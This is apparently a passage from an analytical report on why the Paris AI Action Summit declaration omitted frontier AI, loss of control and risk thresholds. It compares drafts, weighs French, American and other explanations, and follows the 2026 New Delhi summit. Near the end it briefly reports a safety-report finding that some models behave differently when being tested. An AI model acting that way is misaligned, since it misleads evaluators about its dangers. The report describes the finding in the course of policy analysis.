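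Drafters were also cutting back on other subjects. On 4 February, Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported that the text had become less ambitious on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. It gave more prominence to the UN and less to the OECD. It no longer included the forum planned in December. Instead, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a Global Dialogue on AI governance that the UN General Assembly had already agreed.

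Asians in Tech's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) seems to preserve a fragment of another early draft. The pledge reprints a text for companies that the Élysée released for the summit, and it quotes the declaration "adopted on 11 February". The quoted passage is in no published version, so the writers probably copied it from a draft and didn't check it again. In it, the participants aim "to close all digital divides", to protect fundamental freedoms and the environment, and to promote social justice. In the published statement they aim to "bridge" digital divides, and the opening paragraph no longer mentions freedoms or social justice. Human rights moved further down, to a list of questions for "global reflection".

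The statement thus became weaker in general, not only on safety. A government that disliked the researchers' ideas could have caused this, but so could a host trying to get about a hundred countries to agree on a short text. Either way, monitoring would have been an obvious candidate for removal because it required someone to act.

### The version of 7 February may be older than it looks

By filing date, the last draft before publication is the copy of the Élysée statement that the Council's secretariat circulated on 7 February. It still has the sentence about mapping AI governance, which the published text replaces with one that begins "We take notes of efforts and discussions". Comparing only these two versions would suggest that someone changed the sentence in the last four days.

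That is doubtful because the draft of 30 January already has "We take notes", including the mistake in English (the idiom is "take note"). A filing date shows when an official sent a document, which may have been an old one. If the Commission submitted a copy from earlier in January, the organisers replaced the mapping sentence once, before 30 January, and the EU's governments later voted on outdated wording.

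Alternatively, member states may have asked for the mapping sentence at the meeting on 31 January or just after it. The organisers would then have accepted the sentence and later gone back to their previous wording. The Council's remark that the final version reflected governments' comments supports this account, since the mapping sentence is the only substantive difference from the 30 January draft. But this account requires two changes, the second restoring the original wording exactly, while the other requires only one, so an old copy seems slightly more likely. The drafts of 14 and 21 January would probably show which account is right, but neither is public.

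The filed version may combine a new footnote with an older draft. The secretariat described its revision as "a minor update in the title", but the title's wording is the same as in the Council's paper of 4 February. The update was probably the title's footnote, which limits the statement to civil uses of AI and also appears in the published text.

Officials had a reason to drop the mapping sentence, whenever they did so. Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs of the governance group, wrote that its rapporteurs had compiled a review of existing initiatives from what the organisations reported about themselves. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify those reports. It would have been awkward for the declaration to advertise a review that the public could not see.

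The sentence has nothing to do with the dangers of AI, but its history is the only sign that anyone was still rewriting the statement after the EU had voted. The rest of the text was effectively finished by 30 January.

### Cut, or never written in?

None of the three complete versions mentions frontier AI, loss of control or thresholds. They use the word "risks" only once, about "information integrity", meaning the reliability of the news and other information people depend on. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed that reference but warned that governments had not committed to concrete measures. Safety researchers were making much the same complaint about the rest of the statement.

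The evidence about the earlier drafts is indirect, and the best of it comes from Hersey. He had seen an early draft, and in February he wrote about how far the organisers had weakened the language on safety. He listed the monitoring sentence and the institutes' network as the losses. A promise on thresholds would have been a bigger loss than either, so he would almost certainly have reported it if the draft had contained one. He also called the original reference to safety "modest", which would be an odd word for a passage on losing control of AI.

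*Leaked* gives some further support. Transformer's reporter had several sources and was clearly looking for evidence that the French had abandoned the earlier agenda. The article notes that the Seoul promise on thresholds is missing from the draft, but it does not report that anyone had deleted such a passage. Sources angry enough to leak the document would have had strong reason to mention a deletion.

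The researchers' terms were probably never in a French draft, but a delegation could still have proposed them. If one had asked for a sentence on thresholds in its written comments and been refused, the host's drafts would not show it. The drafts also limit how much American pressure can explain. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Times reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had insisted on no reference to existential risk, but by then the text had contained none for at least eleven days.

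The drafters deleted the monitoring sentence and the reference to the institutes' network from a draft, whereas the three terms apparently never appeared in one. The deleted passages referred to things governments had built at Bletchley and Seoul, in some cases on researchers' advice, and the three terms had been used to justify building them.

### The International AI Safety Report

The final edition of the report that Yoshua Bengio had chaired since Bletchley came out at the end of January 2025, just before the summit. More than a hundred people worked on it, according to CSIS. The published statement and the two complete drafts do not mention the report. In *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, Knott singled out this omission as a failing. He is a computer scientist in New Zealand who attended the summit and several events around it.

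The statement does refer to a body with a similar name, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This is a separate project, which governments had agreed to at the UN but had not yet set up in February 2025. The signatories therefore promised to start a panel under the UN and left out the report that governments had already helped to produce.

Lateness is not a convincing explanation. Officials had known for more than a year that the final edition was coming, and at Seoul ministers had welcomed the interim edition within days of its publication. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* puts the Paris statement at 799 words, so another sentence would not have made it much longer.

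Transformer complained that the organisers had pushed the report into a "back room" by giving it a side event. On 9 February, at one of the many side events where Bengio spoke that week, Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice minister who had signed the Beijing red lines, told him that the report was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 of the 400 pages in the Chinese translation. Hersey took this as disparagement. Fu may have been teasing, but her remark was also fair advice about how much of a report negotiators will read.

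The report made no policy recommendations, so those who wanted something from the Paris summit had to ask for it elsewhere, as Bengio had done that month in the Oxford memo.

### What scientists asked for, and when

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published recommendations for the summit in November, before the first known draft (Future of Life Institute, 2024). It was also hosting monthly breakfasts on AI safety in Paris and had co-hosted a symposium at the Sorbonne, so French officials could easily have heard its views. A new edition of the recommendations, addressed to President Macron and his special envoy Anne Bouverot, is dated 6 February, the day the EU's governments finished voting. In it, the institute thanked them for "the clear focus on Action" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Within days it was urging countries not to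 sign.

Dennis, Clifford and three colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published their requests in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* about three weeks before the summit, when the text may still have been open. One of the five was Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. They did not ask for new language about risk because they thought securing the existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them. Demanding too much, they thought, could drive governments away while a new administration was taking office in Washington.

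| What they wanted from Paris | What the published statement has |
|---|---|
| Make the summits the main place for tracking the companies' safety commitments, and add signatories | governments "note" the commitments |
| Renew support for the International AI Safety Report in its current form | no mention |
| New joint research by the institutes' network, and regular public reporting | no mention |
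| Settle the summits' focus, timetable and choice of hosts | a list of coming events, including a summit in Kigali, but no timetable |

This was a modest list, and the statement met none of it. The organisers had already considered one item, since the early draft had promised monitoring. That promise is only weak evidence that the researchers influenced the draft. Their centre did have access, as it had joined Britain's AI safety institute in running a conference in November at which companies discussed their frameworks, and the conference was an official event on the "Road to France". But the frameworks were due before Paris, and any official planning the follow-up would have thought of checking whether they had appeared. If the promise was already in the December draft, it also predates the list by more than a month.

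Other interventions came too late to change anything. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in the week before the summit. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the conference ended with a ten-point call to action, but by then the member states had the final text. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the leaked draft's silence on catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", also in the last week. Knott asked how the content of these side events could get into the agreements that leaders sign. On the Paris timetable, the speakers would have had to make the same case to officials by mid-January.

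The speakers also wanted different things. At the association's conference, Tegmark argued that governments should prevent companies from building AI with human-level general abilities. The economist Joseph Stiglitz thought AI's main problems were social and political, and warned that one company might dominate. Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of technology, wanted companies to account for their energy use and emissions. At another conference that week, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, called AI regulation "medieval".

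The statement is much closer to the views of Stiglitz and Crawford than to Tegmark's. The signatories want to avoid "market concentration", and they welcome an observatory on AI's use of energy. The wording predates the conference, so these talks did not produce it, but researchers had been raising both subjects for years. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Transformer that the energy observatory matched recommendations his organisation had received in a consultation before the summit. He did not say that the consultation had led to the observatory, but his account is still better evidence of outside advice reaching the Paris text than anything on frontier AI.

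Some specialists in philosophy, law and ethics were glad to see the emphasis change. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI called the declaration a "welcome shift" from the focus on AI safety, though they too thought the summit had missed an opportunity.

After the summit, Tegmark complained that the declaration ignored a scientific and political consensus on "smarter-than-human AI systems" that governments had reached at Bletchley. This overstates the Bletchley agreement, whose signatories agreed only on "issues of control" and never mentioned such systems. His complaint was stronger on substance, because the Paris signatories dropped even that milder phrase. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), he called on the next summit to "reset the conversation" and aim for AI that people could control.

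## Why the risk language disappeared at Paris

French officials apparently never included "frontier AI", "loss of control" or "thresholds" in a draft, so the reason for their absence probably predates the negotiations. This is some evidence that France, as host, was responsible. But other governments and scientists can influence a host early, so at least four other explanations need testing. The new American government may have vetoed the terms, a much larger group of countries may have diluted them, sceptical scientists may have persuaded the organisers to leave them out, or nobody may have been left to defend them once Britain was no longer in charge.

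### What France wanted

If France, as host, caused the change, its officials should have been moving away from risk language for their own reasons before the first draft. On 19 July 2024, Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy in charge of the summit, told a Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit because "safety" tends to draw attention to risks and keeps people from being "on the front foot". She wanted no further voluntary commitments. She also asked what a summit about red teaming or "frontier models" would mean to citizens around the world, and said she would rather talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with climate change.

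She said this five months before the earliest known draft and more than three months before the American election, whose result, she remarked, nobody knew. Her statement comes close to conclusive evidence for the host explanation, because she named one of the three terms and gave her reason for avoiding it. She was also speaking in Washington, where the Biden administration had backed the Bletchley agenda, so an envoy trying only to please her audience would have said something else.

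Bouverot planned to keep some of the earlier summits' work. She wanted to "take stock" of what companies had promised, and she hoped to replace voluntary promises with technical standards and public reporting on how well companies met those standards. The sentence about monitoring in the early draft fits this plan. Her stated aims therefore explain why the three terms were missing, but not why the organisers later removed the reference to monitoring.

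Bouverot's reasons went back at least to the spring. She had co-chaired the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, whose report on national strategy, *AI* (2024), she delivered to Macron in March. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that the report largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. The commission suggested that talk of such risks helped to justify rules that would keep newcomers out and protect the companies that already dominated AI, most of them American. One of its examples was an American order that made providers of computing power report foreigners who trained powerful models. The commission called the order a way to slow down other countries' AI, assist economic espionage and strengthen American domination. An official who believed that would not have considered "frontier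 AI" a neutral term, since it named the models that such rules would single out.

France also wanted to protect Mistral, a company then worth about $2 billion that builds open models anyone can download and adapt. France had almost caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules for powerful systems. Transformer pointed out that a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was one of Mistral's co-founders. The company and the government wanted the same thing, so it is hard to separate Mistral's lobbying from the government's own wishes. But Pouget dates Macron's support for open AI to 2018 at the latest, five years before Mistral existed, so the company did not give him the idea.

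French officials also disagreed with the researchers about what governments should regulate. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, told members of parliament in March 2025 that France had always wanted the AI Act to govern the uses of AI and not the technology itself, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). Bouverot had made a similar point on the podcast, saying that the focus should be on AI in a particular setting, such as an airline. The researchers' terms make little sense on that view, because a capability threshold applies to a model regardless of its use.

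Bouverot's best-known remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because she was not denying every serious danger. Transformer reported that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". But "science fiction" described the excited mood at the time of the Bletchley summit, and "no evidence" referred to AI systems escaping human control. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records her telling a parliamentary committee on 5 February 2025 that the more people understand AI, the more they see it as a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than science fiction. By the summit, the phrase had become a slogan. RUSI described banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", which did not encourage discussion of loss of control.

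At the same hearing, Bouverot said the summit's "clear" economic objective was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* added that AI systems should be "compatible with our world view" and preserve sovereignty. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France as the summit opened. The British government had also courted investors in 2023 while warning about extreme risks, so wanting investment does not by itself keep those warnings out of a declaration.

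The change of name is even weaker evidence of why the risk language disappeared. As Pouget noted, South Korea had already dropped "safety" from its summit's title and added innovation and inclusion, and governments signed their most detailed language on risk there.

### The American conditions

According to RUSI, The Times reported on the first day of the Paris summit that the United States had set three conditions for the statement: no mention of existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, Torchio (2025) attributes the same three objections to the American delegation.

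Washington does not appear to have removed the risk language. As far as anyone can tell from the drafts, the terms were already missing before Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The organisers also clearly made no effort to meet the other two American conditions. The published text cites resolutions of the UN General Assembly, the UN's Global Digital Compact and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and it lists "making AI sustainable for people and the planet" among its priorities. It met only the American condition on risk language, which the French had already met for their own reasons.

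Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reports that the organisers drafted the statement with input from Biden's officials. These officials had signed the Seoul promise on thresholds a few months earlier. Either they accepted a draft without thresholds, or they asked for them to be included and the French refused. In both cases, the terms were missing while a government that had accepted them was still involved in the drafting.

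The declaration's title makes it unlikely that the French left out the risk language because they guessed what Trump would want. They had time to do so, since the first known draft dates from five weeks after his election. But an official writing for the new administration would hardly have put "Inclusive and Sustainable" in the title. In the week before the summit, Transformer's sources were already predicting that Washington would object to those words.

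American pressure could still explain some of the smaller cuts. The organisers removed the monitoring of companies' commitments and the reference to the network of AI safety institutes before 30 January, perhaps in the ten days after the inauguration, but nobody has published a date for the earlier wording. The pressure may also have discouraged other governments from asking for a sentence on risk in the last days, and the drafts would not show this.

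The French and American governments disagreed about European regulation, the UN and the environment, but each independently distrusted talk of extreme risk. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Bouverot's commission had voiced much the same suspicion eleven months earlier.

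### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

On 11 February, neither the US nor Britain initially explained why it had not signed the declaration, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

The American reasons for not signing are known mainly from press reports and Vance's speech. The Times, in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, reported that the administration opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed the organisers to remove language about open, transparent and ethical AI and about international frameworks. Vance told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He also warned them against working with authoritarian governments. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*,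 reported for the German broadcaster DW that China had signed.

According to a Worldcrunch analysis, the wording was a minor problem compared with Vance's worldview. If so, France could not have won the American signature by editing the statement. The statement contains no binding rules or promises to regulate, so it posed little threat to American companies. The refusal makes more sense as a rejection of joint statements of this kind.

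The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Britain's fuller explanation. The government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington and said it had acted in the national interest. Britain also signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so it did not share the American dislike of environmental language.

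Few commentators took the British statement at face value, and they disagreed about what lay behind it:

- Tasioulas and colleagues at Oxford saw a wish to align with the United States, along with an older preference for less precaution than the EU's.
- Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy whose essay eTrade for all reposted, thought that Britain had staked its standing on AI safety and disliked seeing the subject pushed aside.
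- The RUSI article that described the banners interpreted the refusal as possible willingness to defend what Bletchley had begun.
- Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with.

Britain's official reason for not signing fits the text, which is vague about governance and doesn't mention national security. But Chappaz said that Britain had been heavily involved in the preparations, so its officials had weeks to propose a sentence on security, and nobody has reported that they did. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI safety institute, told Transformer that if the Americans declined to sign, Britain should "strongly consider" declining too. That is roughly what happened. I think the British government probably meant its criticism, but would have signed the same text if the United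 States had.

The British government had introduced loss of control to the summits, but it did not complain that the Paris declaration left it out. Its spokesman objected to missing answers on security, and days later Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, CSIS reported. Ministers had not abandoned the idea of loss of control. RUSI quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as calling the loss of control over advanced AI "catastrophic", but ministers chose not to make it their public reason for not signing.

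### More than a hundred countries

Britain had limited its summit to about 100 people from 30 countries. France hosted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS. Chappaz said that France had invited the whole world, not only the countries that develop well-known models. A larger group should produce a weaker text. Jessica Galissaire, an expert quoted by Euronews, said that a search for the "smallest common denominator" often ends in "a very weak statement, or even platitudes".

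The statement reflects the newcomers' priorities. It deals with digital divides and helping developing countries build AI capacity, and it establishes a platform for AI in the public interest. Bouverot had said in July that countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia needed access to computing power, data and practical training, and that she heard this wherever she went.

If developing countries had diluted the risk language, it should have appeared in an early draft and been removed as comments came in. Seven of them, including India, had already accepted "frontier" and "issues of control" at Bletchley, in a text that also promised them help building capacity. A declaration can cover both risk and capacity if its host wants it to.

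Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, at least 30 had signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Keeping the old vocabulary would have meant asking more than half of the signatories to accept it for the first time, on a subject that most of them had not raised. That could have been a reason to leave the terms out of the first draft. But France chose the guests, so this reason is better treated as part of the host explanation than as an alternative to it.

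### Sceptical scientists

Scientists disagreed about these risks in public, and some of the sceptics had official positions in France. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, were members of the commission co-chaired by Bouverot, who has a doctorate in AI. On 5 February, Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry, told the parliamentary committee that the debate was divided into "techno-optimists" and "alarmists", though he was speaking for himself and not the ministry. The other two witnesses that morning were Bouverot and a Google executive.

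Scientists may therefore have shaped the Paris text as much as they shaped Bletchley, but by helping to keep risk language out. The objection raised about Bletchley also applies here. Governments pick their own experts, and Macron's interest in open AI was years older than the commission. The commission's members probably gave French officials better arguments for a view they already held, much as Bengio and Christiano had given the British better words for theirs.

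The text of the Paris statement is a further reason to doubt that scientific disagreement was decisive. Researchers disagree most about loss of control, and much less about whether models could help with cyberattacks or whether developers should test for this. A government responding to the state of the debate would have cut the most disputed claim first and kept the testing. It might also have recorded the doubts, as the Seoul ministers had by asking for more empirical data. The Paris statement neither keeps the testing nor records the doubts.

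### Nobody to defend the wording

The earlier wording may have depended on Britain. If so, only subjects with a permanent organisation behind them should have survived the change of host. The Paris statement mostly fits this pattern. It names the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20, nearly all of which have staff or member governments who notice when the organisation is left out. It omits the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat Britain supplied, and the network of institutes, which had met only once before Paris.

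The researchers' terms survived the change of host at Seoul, but Britain co-chaired that summit and helped with the drafting. Paris was the first summit that Britain did not help to run, and by then Sunak had lost an election. *The AI Race* (2025), a commentary in Modern Diplomacy, argued that the long-term success of the series depended on solving its structural and institutional problems. Some European officials, however, told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits and working through the UN and other existing bodies instead.

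A permanent body would not have been enough, however. The OECD was already working on risk thresholds, but the drafters named it in a list without mentioning the thresholds.

The lack of a defender also cannot explain why the French left the terms out, only why it was so easy to do. France's own preferences were the main cause, and they were in place by mid-2024 at the latest. They largely determined how broad the invitation was and which experts were chosen. American pressure came last and can explain at most a few deletions in January and a missing signature.

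### Abandoned promises or a useful correction

People who had worked on the earlier summits thought governments had broken their word. Max Tegmark told the columnist Parmy Olson that the ambiguous pledges were "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". He wanted the summit to turn the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul into requirements for companies to test new systems and share the results. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the first of the two RUSI articles, thought the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority. He admitted that he and others in the field had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. Yoshua Bengio had said before the summit that recent experiments made it impossible to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, and that most governments greatly underestimated the changes ahead.

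Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", and critics often cite him alongside the others, but his complaint was broader than theirs. According to The Times, he wanted governments to ensure that democracies controlled AI, to prepare for security threats and to get ahead of the economic disruption. Only the point about security threats overlaps with the risk language missing from the declaration, and China, which signed, would not have welcomed the call for democracies to control AI.

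Other commentators were pleased. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the shift away from "existential threats" and thought the statement reflected common concerns about sustainability, human rights, inclusion and work. Kurbalija went further and called the summit a success because it moved attention from speculative dangers to problems people already had. CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good*, which summarises his essay, describes this as a more pragmatic approach.

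Kurbalija wrote that merely to "note" the safety commitments comes close to ignoring them, which was Tegmark's complaint. The two sides disagree about whether the commitments deserved more weight in the text.

The complaint is plainly right on one point, since the signatories did not produce the proposals on thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped for, or explain why. It is less clearly right about the companies' commitments. Governments stopped monitoring them but did not withdraw them, so "abandoned" is too strong a word.

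The case that Paris was a correction depends on whether it did more about present harms than the earlier summits had, and its text is disappointing on this point. It promises observatories on energy and jobs, and it warns against market concentration, which is new. But it contains nothing on bias, privacy or accountability. The Bletchley signatories had listed all three among the issues to address, although their declaration was supposed to have ignored present harms.

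Several people who cared mainly about present harms noticed the same weakness. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussion of such harms in Paris was also "notably muted". Kak and Myers West, the directors of the AI Now Institute, attended as delegates and had hoped the summit would offer a public-interest alternative to the industry's plans. They concluded that the supposed urgency of a global AI race was about to eclipse that alternative. Bouverot had told AFP that she did not want to spend the time "talking only about the risks", The News International reported. The signatories said little about risks of any kind.

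### What each explanation predicts for New Delhi

India was to host the next summit, and researchers were already arguing over what it should aim for. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against returning it to Bletchley's goals. He expected combining extreme risk with inclusion and economic growth to satisfy nobody and produce watered-down texts, so he proposed separate talks among the countries with the strongest technical institutes. The other RUSI article, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, preferred two tracks within the summits, one on frontier AI and one on the public benefits of advanced AI.

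The five explanations make different predictions about India's text, and each could turn out to be wrong.

| Explanation | What the New Delhi text should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The host's aims | India's own priorities from the first draft, with the three terms present only if Indian officials want them | the terms appear although Indian officials had shown no interest in them |
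| American pressure | no existential risk, little on the environment or the UN, and an American signature | an American signature under strong language on the UN and the environment |
| More governments | more signatories and weaker verbs, with specific promises cut between drafts | a longer list of signatories under firmer promises |
| Scientists' disagreement | the terms return in cautious form if the evidence grows and experts move closer together | silence despite growing agreement |
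| No lasting body | the terms stay out until a sympathetic government helps to run a summit or a permanent organisation takes them up | the terms return without either |

If the next declaration also left out the three terms, that would prove little, because the host's aims, the number of governments or the lack of a lasting body could each explain it. An American signature would be more informative. Trump's officials had refused to sign the Paris text, which made generous references to the UN and sustainability. If they signed the next one, its treatment of those two subjects would show how much the drafters had conceded to them. Whether the risk language returned would not show this, because France had dropped it without being asked.

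## After Paris: the India summit and the texts of 2026

The declaration that governments endorsed at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 does not mention frontier AI, loss of control or thresholds, and it does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Nine months later a smaller group of governments, several of which had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, signed a French text about "frontier models" and "AI control incidents".

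### The New Delhi texts

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with its list of signatories. The declaration's seven main sections cover subjects such as skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and access to computing. The section closest to the concerns of Bletchley and Seoul, "Secure and Trusted AI", has two paragraphs. In the first, the signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. In the second, they recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

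The Paris signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy". The New Delhi drafters dropped "safe" and wrote "secure, trustworthy and robust". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* quotes the new wording to show that safety still played a part in the discussions, which is probably true.

India had accepted stronger language before. The Bletchley negotiators copied their list of principles, including safety and human oversight, from the G20 summit that India hosted in 2023. The 2026 declaration includes none of those principles and does not mention the earlier AI summits.

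Companies made separate promises on 19 February, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. They agreed to publish, by the next summit, anonymised findings on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultural settings. "Frontier" in the title refers only to the companies, and loosely, since Sarvam only intended to build frontier models, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit.

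Perrigo (2026) noted in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. Many researchers and campaigners were in New Delhi, and DGA Group reported much discussion at side events of loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people had discussed such risks "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the risks did not reach the official outcome. As with the Oxford memo before Paris, researchers had access, but their concerns were not taken up.

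### What the drafts show

The European Commission told member states in mid-January that it meant to join the talks on the text (Council of the EU, *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions*, 2026). They received a revised draft on 10 February. The published declaration differs from that draft only in its list of endorsers and small corrections to spelling and grammar. The version that the Council circulated on 13 February for the Commission to endorse has the same wording.

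The Indian government said it had waited a day to release the declaration so that more countries could sign, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). The rise in signatories is consistent with this, as India's technology minister expected at least 70 on the Friday and the declaration had 88 by the Saturday. The delay therefore had nothing to do with the declaration's wording.

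No draft from before 10 February is public, so a first Indian version could have contained any of the three terms. The only information about the earlier negotiation comes from the consultancy DGA Group. It reported that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, is missing from the final text. It attributed this to "external pressure" without saying whose. The United States is the obvious candidate, because its officials had objected to the word "inclusive" in Paris, where Vice President Vance also said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The EU reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's products because it thought they duplicated the UN's work.

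If that account is right, India's officials were willing to put "safety" in the name of one of the summit's main products but gave up the word. The loss was small, because a collection of testing tools is much less than a promise on thresholds, and the collection went ahead under another name.

### Who signed

The ministry's list has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. An earlier copy, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, has 89. The count rose because Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later. The United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all signed.

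The United States signed the declaration a day after Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." On the Friday of his speech, it also signed a bilateral declaration with India, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP that American support showed the summit declaration had an agenda "that is AI-industry approved". She was right that Washington gave up nothing by signing, but no reporting suggests that companies had any part in the wording.

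Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, complaining that the text was too vague on governance and national security. The New Delhi declaration is no clearer about governance, and it has only one sentence on security, which mentions "potential security aspects". Britain signed it anyway, and this time the United States did too. This makes Britain's stated reasons for refusing in Paris look incomplete and strengthens the suspicion that it was partly following Washington.

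### The five explanations after New Delhi

| Explanation of the Paris omissions | What happened in New Delhi | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The host's aims | India's development priorities fill the text, but it lost "inclusivity" and "AI Safety Commons" | fits in the main |
| American pressure | no existential risk, no UN, the environment only as energy efficiency, and an American signature | every prediction came true |
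| More governments | 92 endorsers against 60 in Paris, and weaker verbs | fits |
| Scientists' disagreement | silence, although the evidence had grown and experts had moved closer together | fails |
| No lasting body | the terms stayed out, and Britain did not help to run the summit | fits, but so do three others |

American pressure explains the New Delhi declaration better than it explained the Paris text. The French had met only one of Washington's three reported conditions, silence on existential risk, and for their own reasons. The New Delhi declaration also leaves out the UN, as another of the conditions required. A host that merely found talk of extreme risk tiresome would have had no reason to do that, especially while the EU was defending the UN's role. But India may not have needed any pressure, since its officials knew what the Americans had refused to sign a year earlier and could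 have avoided that language from the start.

The summit also reflected its host's wish to focus on development. Before it opened, Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* reported that few people expected tangible progress on governance. Afterwards Nidhi Singh (2026), of the think tank Carnegie India, praised the summit for establishing that spreading AI to ordinary users was a legitimate aim of international cooperation. Indian officials would probably have agreed with her that this aim did not have to wait until governments had dealt with safety.

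### The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report

The New Delhi declaration does not mention the International AI Safety Report. According to the report's announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 3 February 2026), the findings "will inform discussions" at the summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) traces its mandate to the governments that met at Bletchley. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and the experts who wrote it had full control of the content.

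The second edition found that evidence for several risks had grown substantially over the year, and that experts largely agreed on its core findings. One finding directly relevant to control was that some models behave differently when they are being tested, which makes their dangers harder to estimate. If disagreement among scientists had been keeping risk out of the summit texts, this broad agreement was a reason to put a cautious sentence back in.

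The drafters had a week between the report's release and the revised text of 10 February, enough time to add a line welcoming it, as the Seoul ministers had done with the interim edition within days. But Bengio had confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second after commenting on earlier versions. To accept such a line, the Americans would have had to praise a document they had just refused to support. That may be why nobody proposed one, or why a proposal failed. It cannot explain the same omission in Paris, where drafting began while an American government that supported the report was still in office.

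### The summer meetings

Control was not prominent at the June summit of the G7, the group of seven large democracies, either. France hosted it at Évian and invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, among others, to a working lunch. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes nine declarations, of which the one most concerned with AI was about protecting children online. Leaders also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Their texts did not mention the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, although ministers had updated its reporting framework in May.

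The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 member states invited. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of its four themes, and human oversight was part of another. The consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This is the best evidence yet that the number of governments at a summit matters, because most of them want something that the researchers' terms do not provide and will raise it with a host who invites them all.

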